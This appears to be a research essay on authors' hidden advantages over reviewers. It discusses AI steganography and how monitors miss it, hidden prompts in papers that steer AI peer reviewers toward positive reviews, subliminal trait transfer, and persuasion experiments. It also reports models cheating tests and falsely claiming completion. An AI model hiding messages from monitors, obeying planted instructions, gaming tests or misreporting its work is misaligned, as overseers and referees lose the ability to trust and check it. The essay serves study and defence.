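Flint also compares a ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. The ball alone will roll down from anywhere in the valley unless a barrier blocks it. The robot can move the ball over the barrier, so the system can cope with more kinds of disturbance. But the robot also adds new ways to fail. Changing a single bit in its memory might disable it, or a small change to its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls a system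 *retargetable* if a tiny change can give it a different target that it reaches just as well.

### From thermostats to AI agents

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C, and the heater can keep a house up to 30 degrees warmer than the air outside. The installer can't forecast the weather for a particular night next January, but knows that the house will be at about 20°C if the power stays on and the night is no colder than −10°C. The installer therefore only needs to know how cold winters get. How much the heating will cost that night is still uncertain, because the house loses heat twice as fast when it is 0°C outside as when it is 10°C.

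Digital storage can correct itself by comparing copies. Suppose a system keeps three copies of each bit and uses the majority value, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year, independently of the others. If nothing repairs the copies for 1,000 years, the majority has about a three-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If the system compares the copies every year and rewrites any that disagrees, that chance falls to about three in a billion, because two copies would have to flip in the same year. The system preserves whatever its author stored, so it would keep a payroll program's stop date as reliably as its tax tables.

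A contract can correct for events neither party can forecast. A landlord who ties the rent to consumer prices knows roughly how much the rent will buy in ten years, without knowing what prices will be. This works only if someone notices when the tenant underpays and a court enforces the clause.

A contract's wording can also set a target that one party overlooks. Suppose a rent of 1,000 rises with a price index each year but never falls. If the index drops from 100 to 95 and returns to 100 the next year, the rent stays at 1,000 and then rises by 5.3%, to 1,053. Both parties can read the clause, but perhaps only the landlord's lawyer has worked out that the rent rises relative to prices every time they fall and recover.

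A delegated AI agent can correct for more than any of these. A firm that puts one in charge of payroll doesn't need to foresee a change in tax law or a failed bank transfer, because the agent can deal with either. Like Flint's robot, the agent is also easy to retarget, by changing its instructions or training it further. Although a reviewer can read its instructions, nobody can reliably read its aim from its weights. The investigator in AuditBench often failed to find behaviors that researchers had trained into a model, even with tools meant for the purpose.

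### Starting a process that repairs itself

A chaotic system such as the logistic map does not stay under control for long after an agent stops correcting it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's post allows for an exception if one small intervention creates an "agent glider", a process that repairs itself and keeps steering toward the outcome its maker intended.

The name probably refers to the Game of Life, a simulation by the mathematician John Conway in which a five-cell pattern called a glider moves across a grid, returning to the same shape every four steps. But a glider cannot repair damage, and most collisions destroy it.

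Living things are better evidence that such processes are possible. The tree in Flint's essay grew from a seed and can regrow after someone cuts it off at the base. In 1859 Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits on his estate in Victoria, Australia, for hunting. Within several decades rabbits had spread across much of the continent. Western Australia built more than 1,800 kilometers of fence but failed to keep them out. In 1950 scientists released a virus that killed most of the rabbits, but the survivors passed on their resistance and the population partly recovered.

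Austin started a self-repairing process, but this gave him no special knowledge of where it would lead. An ecologist who had never met him might have predicted the result better. The rabbits were not working toward a target he had chosen, and evolution changed them along the way. Authorship gives an advantage in prediction only if the process keeps returning to a state its author had in mind. Rabbits and trees are not evidence that anyone can design such a process for a target of their choice.

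The fence and the virus also illustrate the objection that other controllers will resist. When two self-correcting systems have different targets, knowing one target is not enough to predict the outcome. If a heater set to 22°C and an air conditioner set to 18°C share a room, both may run constantly, and the temperature then depends mainly on which is more powerful. The commenter who proposed the agent glider adds that people could make themselves harder to steer by basing some decisions on random numbers the agent cannot influence. So an author who knows exactly how a design corrects itself still needs a model of the world to know who will oppose it.

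### The argument for lock-in

An institution with no serious rivals would not have this problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that such an institution could pursue the same values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It would depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The values could be almost anything, such as keeping decisions democratic, banning certain weapons or honoring a particular religion. They claim this is feasible, not that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky had relied on a similar idea in a series of blog posts, and in *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

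The argument does not require anyone to forecast events far ahead. Finnveden and colleagues treat the weather and the genes of future people as random, and call an institution stable if it would very probably survive whatever happens. This standard is demanding over long periods. An institution with a 90% chance of lasting a century can have about a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, but for the same chance of lasting a million years, that yearly risk must fall to about one in ten million.

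The institution would have to preserve its values exactly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing them as minds, either emulations of human brains or AI systems that have spent a long time learning what the founders meant. The institution could then consult these minds about new cases. Error correction would protect the data, and copies in many places would survive anything short of a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction. This part of the argument is well supported, but it holds only if the copies fail independently. A flaw in software that every copy uses could affect them all, and error correction would also preserve any misunderstanding of the founders' values.

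AI systems would also have to act on these values faithfully. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to ensure this, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The systems would not need to be more capable than people or match the founders' values perfectly, and they could be slow and expensive because a dominant institution would have no competitors. If researchers do not solve even this version in time, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems would probably rule the world, so ordinary human politics would not continue. The founders would still have failed, because any resulting stability would not serve the values they chose.

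Even a faithful system has to learn about a changing world, and its values may change as it learns. The institution could restart the original version for important decisions, or have less-informed copies supervise better-informed ones. It could also give copies the same facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. Disagreement would suggest that something irrelevant was influencing their judgment, but their values could have changed even if they agreed.

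Testing might also miss a system that misbehaves only on inputs it can recognize but its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a particular very large number. Finnveden and colleagues, who raise this possibility themselves, suggest supervising systems whenever such an input appears, or examining their internal computations. As a last resort, the institution could halt philosophical inquiry and even technological progress, so that its values never had to cover anything new. This would probably make its values more stable, but the institution might then be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

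The institution also has to survive threats from outside. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. At that rate, civilization would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. They expect an AI civilization to do better, because it could run on nuclear power or stored energy if dust from an asteroid impact or a volcano blocked the sun. The institution could use surveillance against human opponents, if necessary by assigning an AI system to watch each person. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, since a single attack might do more damage where power is centralized. They also make an exception for alien civilizations, which might be stronger than the institution.

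Much of this assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. Past attempts at permanence, such as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years, are not encouraging. Finnveden and colleagues respond that regimes have fallen to invasion, revolt, new technology and the deaths of leaders, and that none of these has to threaten a dominant institution run by AI.

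This is a reasonable reply to the historical evidence, but it deals only with known causes of failure. For the failure rate to be as low as one in ten million per year, unknown causes must also be very rare. Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about alignment and drift than about the rest, and they say they cannot exclude every source of drift. Their argument supports stability over centuries better than stability over millions of years.

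### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster can also affect an outcome by publishing a forecast of it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Publishing a prediction can also make it false, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and so many take it that it becomes congested.

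Suppose the default rate among a group of borrowers is 5% plus half the rate the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 5%, then 7.5% of them default. The bank updates its prediction to 7.5%, and 8.75% default. With further updates, the predictions approach 10%, where prediction and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces.

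The bank adjusts its forecast to match the default rate, whereas a thermostat adjusts the temperature to match its setting. If a recession adds 5 percentage points to the default rate, the bank's predictions and actual defaults will both climb to 20%, and nothing in this process will bring defaults back down to 10%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, point out that a forecaster in this position can reduce its errors in two ways. Write $R(\theta, D)$ for the average error of a model $\theta$ on data $D$, $D(\phi)$ for the data that people generate under the current model $\phi$, and $D(\theta)$ for the data they would generate under $\theta$. The error of $\theta$ once it is in use is then

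$$R(\theta, D(\theta)) = R(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[R(\theta, D(\theta)) - R(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

An agent can reduce the first term by *learning*, which means predicting people well as they are now, or reduce the term in brackets by *steering*, which means changing people so that they become easier to predict. For example, a video platform can learn what its users like, or promote certain videos until users watch what it predicted.

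A reviewer who saw the forecast and understood people as well as the forecaster did could work out its effect, so most of the forecaster's advantage would disappear in the world-model test, even though steering looks like authorship. A reviewer with only a record of past forecasts and outcomes is worse off. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find *calibrated* predictions efficiently, even when people respond to them abruptly. Calibrated means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. That reviewer might therefore think the forecaster was very good at predicting and had no influence.

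A forecast can also be calibrated without being useful. Suppose an event is certain to happen if the forecaster announces a 100% chance, but has a 50% chance if the forecaster announces 50%. Both announcements are calibrated, but only the first lets anyone know what will happen. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data their own use produces. A model can do this without keeping the outcome at any particular target.

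### Who can predict the result

The following table separates whether anything corrects the outcome from whether other people can see how the artifact works.

| | Mechanism and target readable | Mechanism or target hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Correction present** | A thermostat with a visible dial. Anyone can predict the room's temperature months ahead. | An AI agent with an undisclosed aim. Its author can predict the result better than a reviewer while the corrections continue. |
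| **Correction absent** | A trial program with a stated expiry date. Anyone can predict when it will stop, but its wider effects need a forecast. | The payroll program that stops on 31 March. Only its author expects the stop, but its wider effects need a forecast. |

An author can therefore keep an advantage over a reviewer even in a world too chaotic to forecast. The payroll program still stops as planned because stopping depends on little except the computer's clock. Other consequences last because something keeps correcting them. But a predictable outcome gives the author an advantage only if the mechanism or its target is hidden. A homeowner who can read the thermostat's dial knows as much about next January's room temperature as the installer does.

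Correction can also make a hidden target easier to find. If someone covers the thermostat's dial, a visitor can open a window, close it again and see what temperature the room returns to. The payroll program gives no such evidence before 31 March. A reviewer could study an AI agent the same way, by disturbing its work and watching what it restores.

An agent's aim is harder to identify than a thermostat's, because many aims can lead to the same behavior. An agent that wants the payroll to run correctly and one that wants to keep its access to the firm's bank account would both fix a failed transfer. To distinguish them, a reviewer would have to find a situation where they would act differently, such as an order to hand the account over to someone else. *Defining optimization* makes the related point that a formal definition of optimization may not be enough to determine in practice whether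 a given system is optimizing.

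## Messages written for effects that reviewers do not see

Suppose a developer trains an AI system to produce pictures of cats and wants none of them to contain a hidden message. In Arbital's version of this example, the reviewer cannot tell a plain picture from one with a message in it. As with the payroll program, both get the same score, so training does not favor the plain one.

A reviewer could eventually find the payroll program's stop date by running the program on enough dates. Looking at the picture again doesn't help in the same way, because it affects the reviewer exactly as any other cat picture would. The author wants to produce a response in the *intended reader*, who may be a person or an AI system. A message's effect depends on both the message and its reader, so a reviewer who reads it learns its effect on the reviewer and has to guess its effect on the intended reader.

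That guess can go wrong for three reasons. The intended reader may be able to decode something the reviewer cannot. The author may know how that reader tends to respond. Or the reader may be a different kind of system, which reacts to things a person would ignore or never see.

### Messages that only some readers can decode

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The usual way to detect it is to compare a suspect item with a collection of ordinary ones and look for statistical differences. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that this requires a collection known to contain no hidden messages. Nobody has one for the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Normal reasoning varies a lot between models, and picking out the ordinary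 examples would already require a way to detect hidden messages. The comparison also fails against the best hiding methods, which produce items with exactly the same statistics as ordinary ones.

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what readers do with a message instead. The *receiver* is a reader that may know how to decode it. The *sentinel* is a trusted reader of similar ability that does not know the code. An auditor gives both the same task, with and without the message, and scores their answers. Write $U_{\text{rec}}(X)$ for the best average score the receiver can achieve from the task information $X$ alone, and $U_{\text{rec}}(X, Z)$ for its best average score when it also has the message $Z$. The usefulness of the message to the receiver is

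$$I_{\text{rec}} = U_{\text{rec}}(X, Z) - U_{\text{rec}}(X)$$

and $I_{\text{sen}}$ is the same quantity for the sentinel. The *steganographic gap* is the difference:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}$$

Dividing $\Delta$ by $I_{\text{rec}}$ gives a normalized gap, which is the share of the message's usefulness that the sentinel misses.

Suppose a banker posts a cat picture to tell a friend which of four companies a rival is about to buy. Without the picture, the friend and the sentinel would each guess correctly 25% of the time. With it, the friend is right 85% of the time and the sentinel 40%, perhaps because the caption contains a clue. The picture raises the friend's accuracy by 60 percentage points and the sentinel's by 15, so the gap is 45 points and the normalized gap is 0.75.

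This is close to the world-model test, because the sentinel should differ from the receiver only in not knowing the code. The code is part of the design record, so the banker has an authorship advantage over the reviewer and has shared that advantage with the friend.

Anwar and colleagues created hidden reasoning artificially because, they say, current models show only early signs of an ability to hide messages. In one experiment, they trained models to track a series of coin flips using code words for heads and tails. The normalized gap was about zero when the same model served as receiver and sentinel, and 0.92 when the receiver used four code words and the sentinel had learned none. In two other pairings, the sentinel did not know two of the code words, but the gap was 0.29 in one and 0.70 in the other, so the number of unfamiliar words is evidently a poor guide to how much a reader will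 miss.

In another experiment, which resembles the payroll program, Anwar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and had it write programs that behaved differently on one secret input. Readers then tried to find the secret input from the reasoning. The model's advantage over every sentinel grew with the number of ciphered examples it had trained on. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 missed less than those based on the newer GPT-5, possibly because they shared some tendencies with the model that wrote the reasoning, though GPT-5 may also have been more reluctant to help.

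A model can also use a code that isn't secret. In a loan experiment, a rule in the training data accepted every Welsh applicant and rejected every English one. The model had to summarize each application and then predict the decision from its summary alone. Training penalized any mention of nationality but rewarded a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones. An untrained model that read the summaries predicted the decision as accurately as the trained model did, at about 88%. Neither model could work out the applicant's nationality from the summary, so a reviewer could have predicted most decisions without learning that they depended on nationality.

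The measure has several weaknesses, most of which Anwar and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on the task the auditor chooses. In one test, the cipher disguised words but not numbers, so a sentinel could still solve math problems from the reasoning. The measure also missed remarks the researchers inserted to suggest the model knew someone was evaluating it. A receiver might also do badly on purpose, or wait until after the audit to use the message. If the cat picture contained an instruction to act on 31 March, a test in February might show no gap.

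A positive gap does not prove that anyone hid anything. A cardiologist's note is more useful to another cardiologist than to a reader with no medical training, even if its author did not mean to conceal anything. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying more capable sentinels, because a gap that persists is better evidence of a code. They also assume that the auditor can show the message to the receiver under controlled conditions. That is reasonable when an AI model writes reasoning for its own use, since the auditor can run the same model again. But an auditor who finds a cat picture on a public website may not know who the receiver is.

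### Messages written for a particular person

Some messages contain nothing to decode. Suppose a supplier knows that a firm's bookkeeper pays any invoice below $500 without checking it, and so splits a doubtful $900 bill into two $450 invoices. A reviewer who didn't know the bookkeeper's habit would see nothing odd about the invoices, but one who knew it could work out why there were two. Under the world-model test, this is therefore a forecasting advantage.

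Experiments on persuasion suggest how much an author gains by knowing about the reader. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic personal information about the other. GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds than human debaters of increasing its opponent's agreement. If human debaters succeeded 40% of the time, for example, GPT-4 would succeed about 55% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4's lead over people was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

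A much larger study found that tailoring made little difference. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They tried three kinds of tailoring:

- giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it
- training the model on conversations labeled with personal information
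- using a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant

On average, tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no tailoring method added more than one point. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised their effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, a gain about five times as large as the average gain from tailoring.

Studies of charitable donations also have mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so tailoring can backfire when the author misjudges the reader. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave. A reviewer therefore can't reliably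 judge what a message will make people do by asking them how they felt about it.

### Persuasion by volume

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group.

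| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, had spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then had about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose by only one point, and that increase could have been due to chance.

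The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the change in opinion, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did.

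The AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups of participants the researchers examined. This suggests that a reviewer could often anticipate a message's effect without knowing much about the individual reader. The experiments did not directly compare tailored with untailored messages, but a method that works in nearly every group leaves less to gain from tailoring.

Checking the claims is harder for the reviewer. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (correlation 0.05). A reviewer who read the conversation as quickly as the participants would probably miss the same errors.

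The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants talked with an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

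So an author can't count on persuasion lasting the way the payroll programmer can count on the stop date. An agent that talked to the same people repeatedly might be able to renew the effect when it faded, but nobody tested that here. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and people might respond differently to a friend or when more was at stake.

### Chaos in the brain

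One imaginable way to manipulate a person is to simulate their brain, try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that works best. AI Impacts argues that this plan would fail because the brain is chaotic, so even an extremely accurate copy would stop behaving like the original within about a second.

A manipulator would then have to use rules of thumb about how people behave. The best rules might work better than the ones people use now, but AI Impacts thinks it plausible that the limit on manipulation is fairly low. It suggests comparing this limit with the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but it had not done so itself.

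The argument is strongest against a plan that depends on one person saying exactly the right thing at the right moment. Most persuasion requires much less precision. AI Impacts itself allows that people's behavior may be statistically predictable, and an author who writes to many readers only needs to know how they will shift on average.

Suppose one version of a sales letter persuades 4% of readers to order and another persuades 5%. For a single reader, the choice between them hardly matters, since neither letter is likely to produce an order. Among 100,000 readers, the first would produce about 4,000 orders and the second about 5,000. If readers decide independently, chance would typically change either total by fewer than 70. In general, for $N$ readers with a probability $p$ of ordering, a difference of $d$ in that probability is larger than the typical chance variation by a factor of

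$$\frac{Nd}{\sqrt{Np(1-p)}} = d\sqrt{\frac{N}{p(1-p)}}$$

This is about 15 when $N = 100{,}000$, $d = 0.01$ and $p = 0.05$, but less than 0.05 with a single reader. The author can therefore be almost certain which letter will do better without predicting what any individual reader will do.

The calculation fails if something affects many readers at once, such as a news story about the company on the morning the letter arrives. The author also needs evidence that the second letter works better, perhaps from a trial that sends both letters to a small sample. A reviewer with the trial results could make the same forecast, so having many readers does not by itself give the author an advantage.

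Chaos is a bigger obstacle when the author needs a particular response from one person, such as the official who must approve a plan. But in a conversation, the persuader can read each reply before choosing the next message, so it only needs to predict a little at a time. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Responding to the reader may explain part of the difference, though the conversations also gave the AI more room for facts.

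The comparison with skilled human persuaders partly answers the question AI Impacts left open. AI exceeded the best human performance in those experiments, so human skill was not the limit. But it led by only a few points on a 100-point scale, which is far from being able to make anyone believe anything.

### Messages written for AI systems

In June 2025, people discovered that some research papers posted online contained instructions to language models, hidden from human readers. *Publish to Perish* (2025) says the instructions were clearly meant to influence any model that a referee asked to review the paper.

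*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes ten papers that contained hidden instructions to give a positive review, in some cases without mentioning any weaknesses. Three others contained hidden instructions for the model to recommend accepting the paper. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) reports that an earlier investigation had found 18 such papers, some with detailed instructions for evaluating the work.

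These messages were in plain English, so the authors did not need to share a code with the intended reader. They relied on two differences between a language model and a person. The model receives text from the file that a person does not see on the page, and it may obey an instruction that a human referee would find insulting. A reviewer who understood language models as well as the authors did would know that such an instruction could work, but not whether a particular paper contained one. The authors did know what their own paper contained, which is an authorship advantage, but a weak one, because anyone who examined all the text in the file would find the instruction.

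The International Conference on Machine Learning announced in 2025 that hiding an instruction in a paper to get a favorable review was scientific misconduct. It said this applied even though its rules did not allow referees to have language models write their reviews. In 2026 its organizers used hidden instructions themselves to catch referees who used language models after agreeing not to, and rejected almost 500 papers that those referees had submitted.

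### Subliminal learning

Training data can affect a language model even when it contains nothing that a person would recognize as a message. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it was sometimes more likely to choose cats.

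Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started training from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize the theoretical explanation, which depends on the teacher and student having started out as the same model. A simplified version goes as follows. Let $\delta$ be the small change in the weights that made the teacher love cats. For some input, let $g$ be a list of how much the model's output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $g \cdot \delta$. One step of training to reduce this difference changes the student's weights by $\eta\,(g \cdot \delta)\,g$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, multiply it by $\delta$:

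$$\delta \cdot \eta\,(g \cdot \delta)\,g = \eta\,(g \cdot \delta)^2 \geq 0$$

The result is never negative, so learning to imitate the teacher on any subject, including lists of numbers, tends to move the student toward the teacher's weights. The student may also acquire some of the teacher's preference for cats. If the two models started from different weights, the same change could have quite different effects in each, and the argument no longer applies.

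Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared starting point matters. They compared students trained on numbers from a biased teacher with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased one. When the teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of the students preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students exceeded every control, and the median increase was 0.8 points. In a few cases the increase was much larger, up to 61 points.

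The teacher and student therefore don't need to share a base model, but sharing one makes the effect far stronger when the student learns from lists of numbers. It made no consistent difference whether they shared one when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished lists. A reviewer who tests a set of numbers on a model with a different base from the student's could wrongly conclude that the numbers are harmless.

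Inspecting the numbers may not help much either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies, which removed any message in their order. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in their main family of small models, but only 5% to 36% in a second family. A reviewer could count the numbers and notice that the teacher used some more than others, but could not tell from the counts that the difference had anything to do with animals.

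The effect can also be fragile. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training, but in 12.9% without those instructions, not much above the 8.9% for an untrained model. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues did observe the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA is not always necessary. Both groups mainly studied harmless preferences, such as favorite animals, and the effect may differ for other traits.

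The teacher in these experiments produced the numbers but had no authorship advantage, because nothing suggests that it knew how they would affect a student. It did not need to know that a student existed. In this respect, it was like the programmers whose accidental bug froze the Zune players.

The researchers had an authorship advantage because they had told the teacher to love cats and so knew what to ask the student. Someone with only the numbers would have had to guess which of many possible traits to test. If the teacher had acquired a trait by accident, perhaps nobody would have had that advantage.

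Even someone who knows the teacher's trait may not know how much of it the student will acquire. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on invented documents. Putting the statements about bears at the beginning of each document instead of the end left the teachers' preference about as strong, but their students acquired much less of it. Since developers often train one model on the output of another, a trait could pass between models without anyone writing a message or knowing to look for it.

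## Whether the author's advantage grows as AI builds more of the world

Knowing about one payroll program gives its author only a small advantage. Suppose AI systems came to write most payroll programs, as well as the bank software that moves the money and the contracts that set the wages. An AI system planning an action might then know hidden properties of nearly everything the action would affect, and its advantage over a reviewer would grow even if it never became better at forecasting. The argument for this has four premises:

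1. A growing share of consequences runs through artifacts that AI systems make.
2. The systems that make these artifacts know hidden properties of them.
3. The AI system choosing an action shares that knowledge.
4. Reviewers do not improve fast enough to keep up.

### How much AI makes

The highest figures come from companies that develop AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the new figure conservative, partly because some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools rather than people. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in April 2026, with human developers reviewing the code. Microsoft's chief executive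 put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025, according to Fortune (2026). All three companies sell AI coding tools, so they have a reason to publicize high figures.

Independent estimates are lower, though they measure different things. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish Python functions written by people from versions that one language model wrote using another's English descriptions of the originals. When they applied it to public code, it classified as AI-written over 30% of new functions by US programmers by the end of 2024, and 23% to 24% in Germany and France. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield found traces of AI use in 17% of the changes that open-source AI projects accepted by mid-2026. This is a minimum, because many programmers leave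 no trace of using AI.

There is less evidence about text. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that by late 2024, language models had helped write as much as 24% of the text in corporate press releases and about 18% in consumer complaints about financial companies. Both shares have probably risen since.

The share of consequences that run through AI-made artifacts is probably growing, but more slowly than AI's share of new code. One reason is that old code keeps running. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business-software company that labeled about 90% of its proposed code changes as AI-written by April 2026. Its codebase had grown from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines since 2024. Even if AI had written every added line and nobody had replaced an old one, AI would have written only 38% of the total. Another reason is that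 some new code has few consequences, such as the exploratory tools that Anthropic's staff build with Claude and that nobody would otherwise have bothered to make.

### What the systems know about their work

According to Anthropic, its engineers still give Claude the goal when building software, but they no longer have to supply the method. Someone who asks for a payroll program knows what it is for, but the reasons for its details may exist only in the model's working notes. It is less clear whether a model can report those reasons later, since experiments on introspection have had mixed results.

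Models seem to know about some of their shortcuts. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, the UK AI Security Institute's Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Current models often state such intentions in their written reasoning, where a reviewer can often catch them.

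Accidental errors, like the Zune bug, give their author no advantage, so more AI-written code could mean many more hidden properties without AI systems knowing much more about them.

### Whether AI is one author

Suppose a model writes a payroll program with a stop date in it, and a year later another instance of the same model decides whether the firm should change banks on 31 March. Unless the second instance can read the original transcript or some notes, it has to find the stop date by inspecting the code, as a human reviewer would.

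The model that acts will often differ from the model that built the artifact. Anthropic released three major models between September 2025 and February 2026, and competing developers have reasons to keep their records from each other. Even one firm may run many agents. Pichai (2026) writes in *Cloud Next '26* that the conversation has moved from whether companies can build an agent to how they can manage thousands. If four developers each produced a quarter of all AI-made artifacts, and each had used four models equally, an acting model would share its weights with the model that made only one artifact in 16, and it would remember making far fewer.

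Sharing weights gives an instance some idea of how another instance works. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI outputs to be more correlated than human ones because agents share weights, data and training methods. Training one model on another's output can also pass on traits through subliminal learning. An instance might therefore guess correctly where its predecessor put a setting or which unusual case it forgot. But this advantage is in forecasting, and it disappears if the reviewer can run the same model and the model will help.

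Models might also treat each other's work differently if they could recognize it. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could pick out their own summaries more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models also favored their own summaries more. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviews other research that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

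Models show a clearer preference for AI-written text in general. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had five models write descriptions of products, research papers and films, then choose between each description and a human-written one of the same item. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

Żatuchin reanalyzed these results to see whether each model had an additional preference for its own text. Let $y_{ij}$ be how often model $j$ chose a description by model $i$ over the human one. The analysis divides it into parts:

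$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i = j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how much all the models like $i$'s writing, and $b_j$ is how much $j$ likes AI writing in general. The term $\gamma$ applies only when a model judges its own text, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. For products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' 77.5% of the time, so $\gamma$ is 0.013.

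To check whether this could be chance, Żatuchin matched the writers with the judges in all 120 possible ways and treated each matched pair as a model judging itself. In 29 of these matchings, the apparent preference was at least as large as the real one. For products, papers and films together, $\gamma$ was 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of 0.05, so a large preference is unlikely, but the analysis could easily have missed a small one. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses running a company that has a commercial interest in the question, since it measures how AI systems describe brands.

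Findings on AI judges are less uniform. Among the studies Żatuchin cites, one tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favored their own answers and nine favored other models'. Several others found that judges favored models from their own family by about 3 to 12 percentage points.

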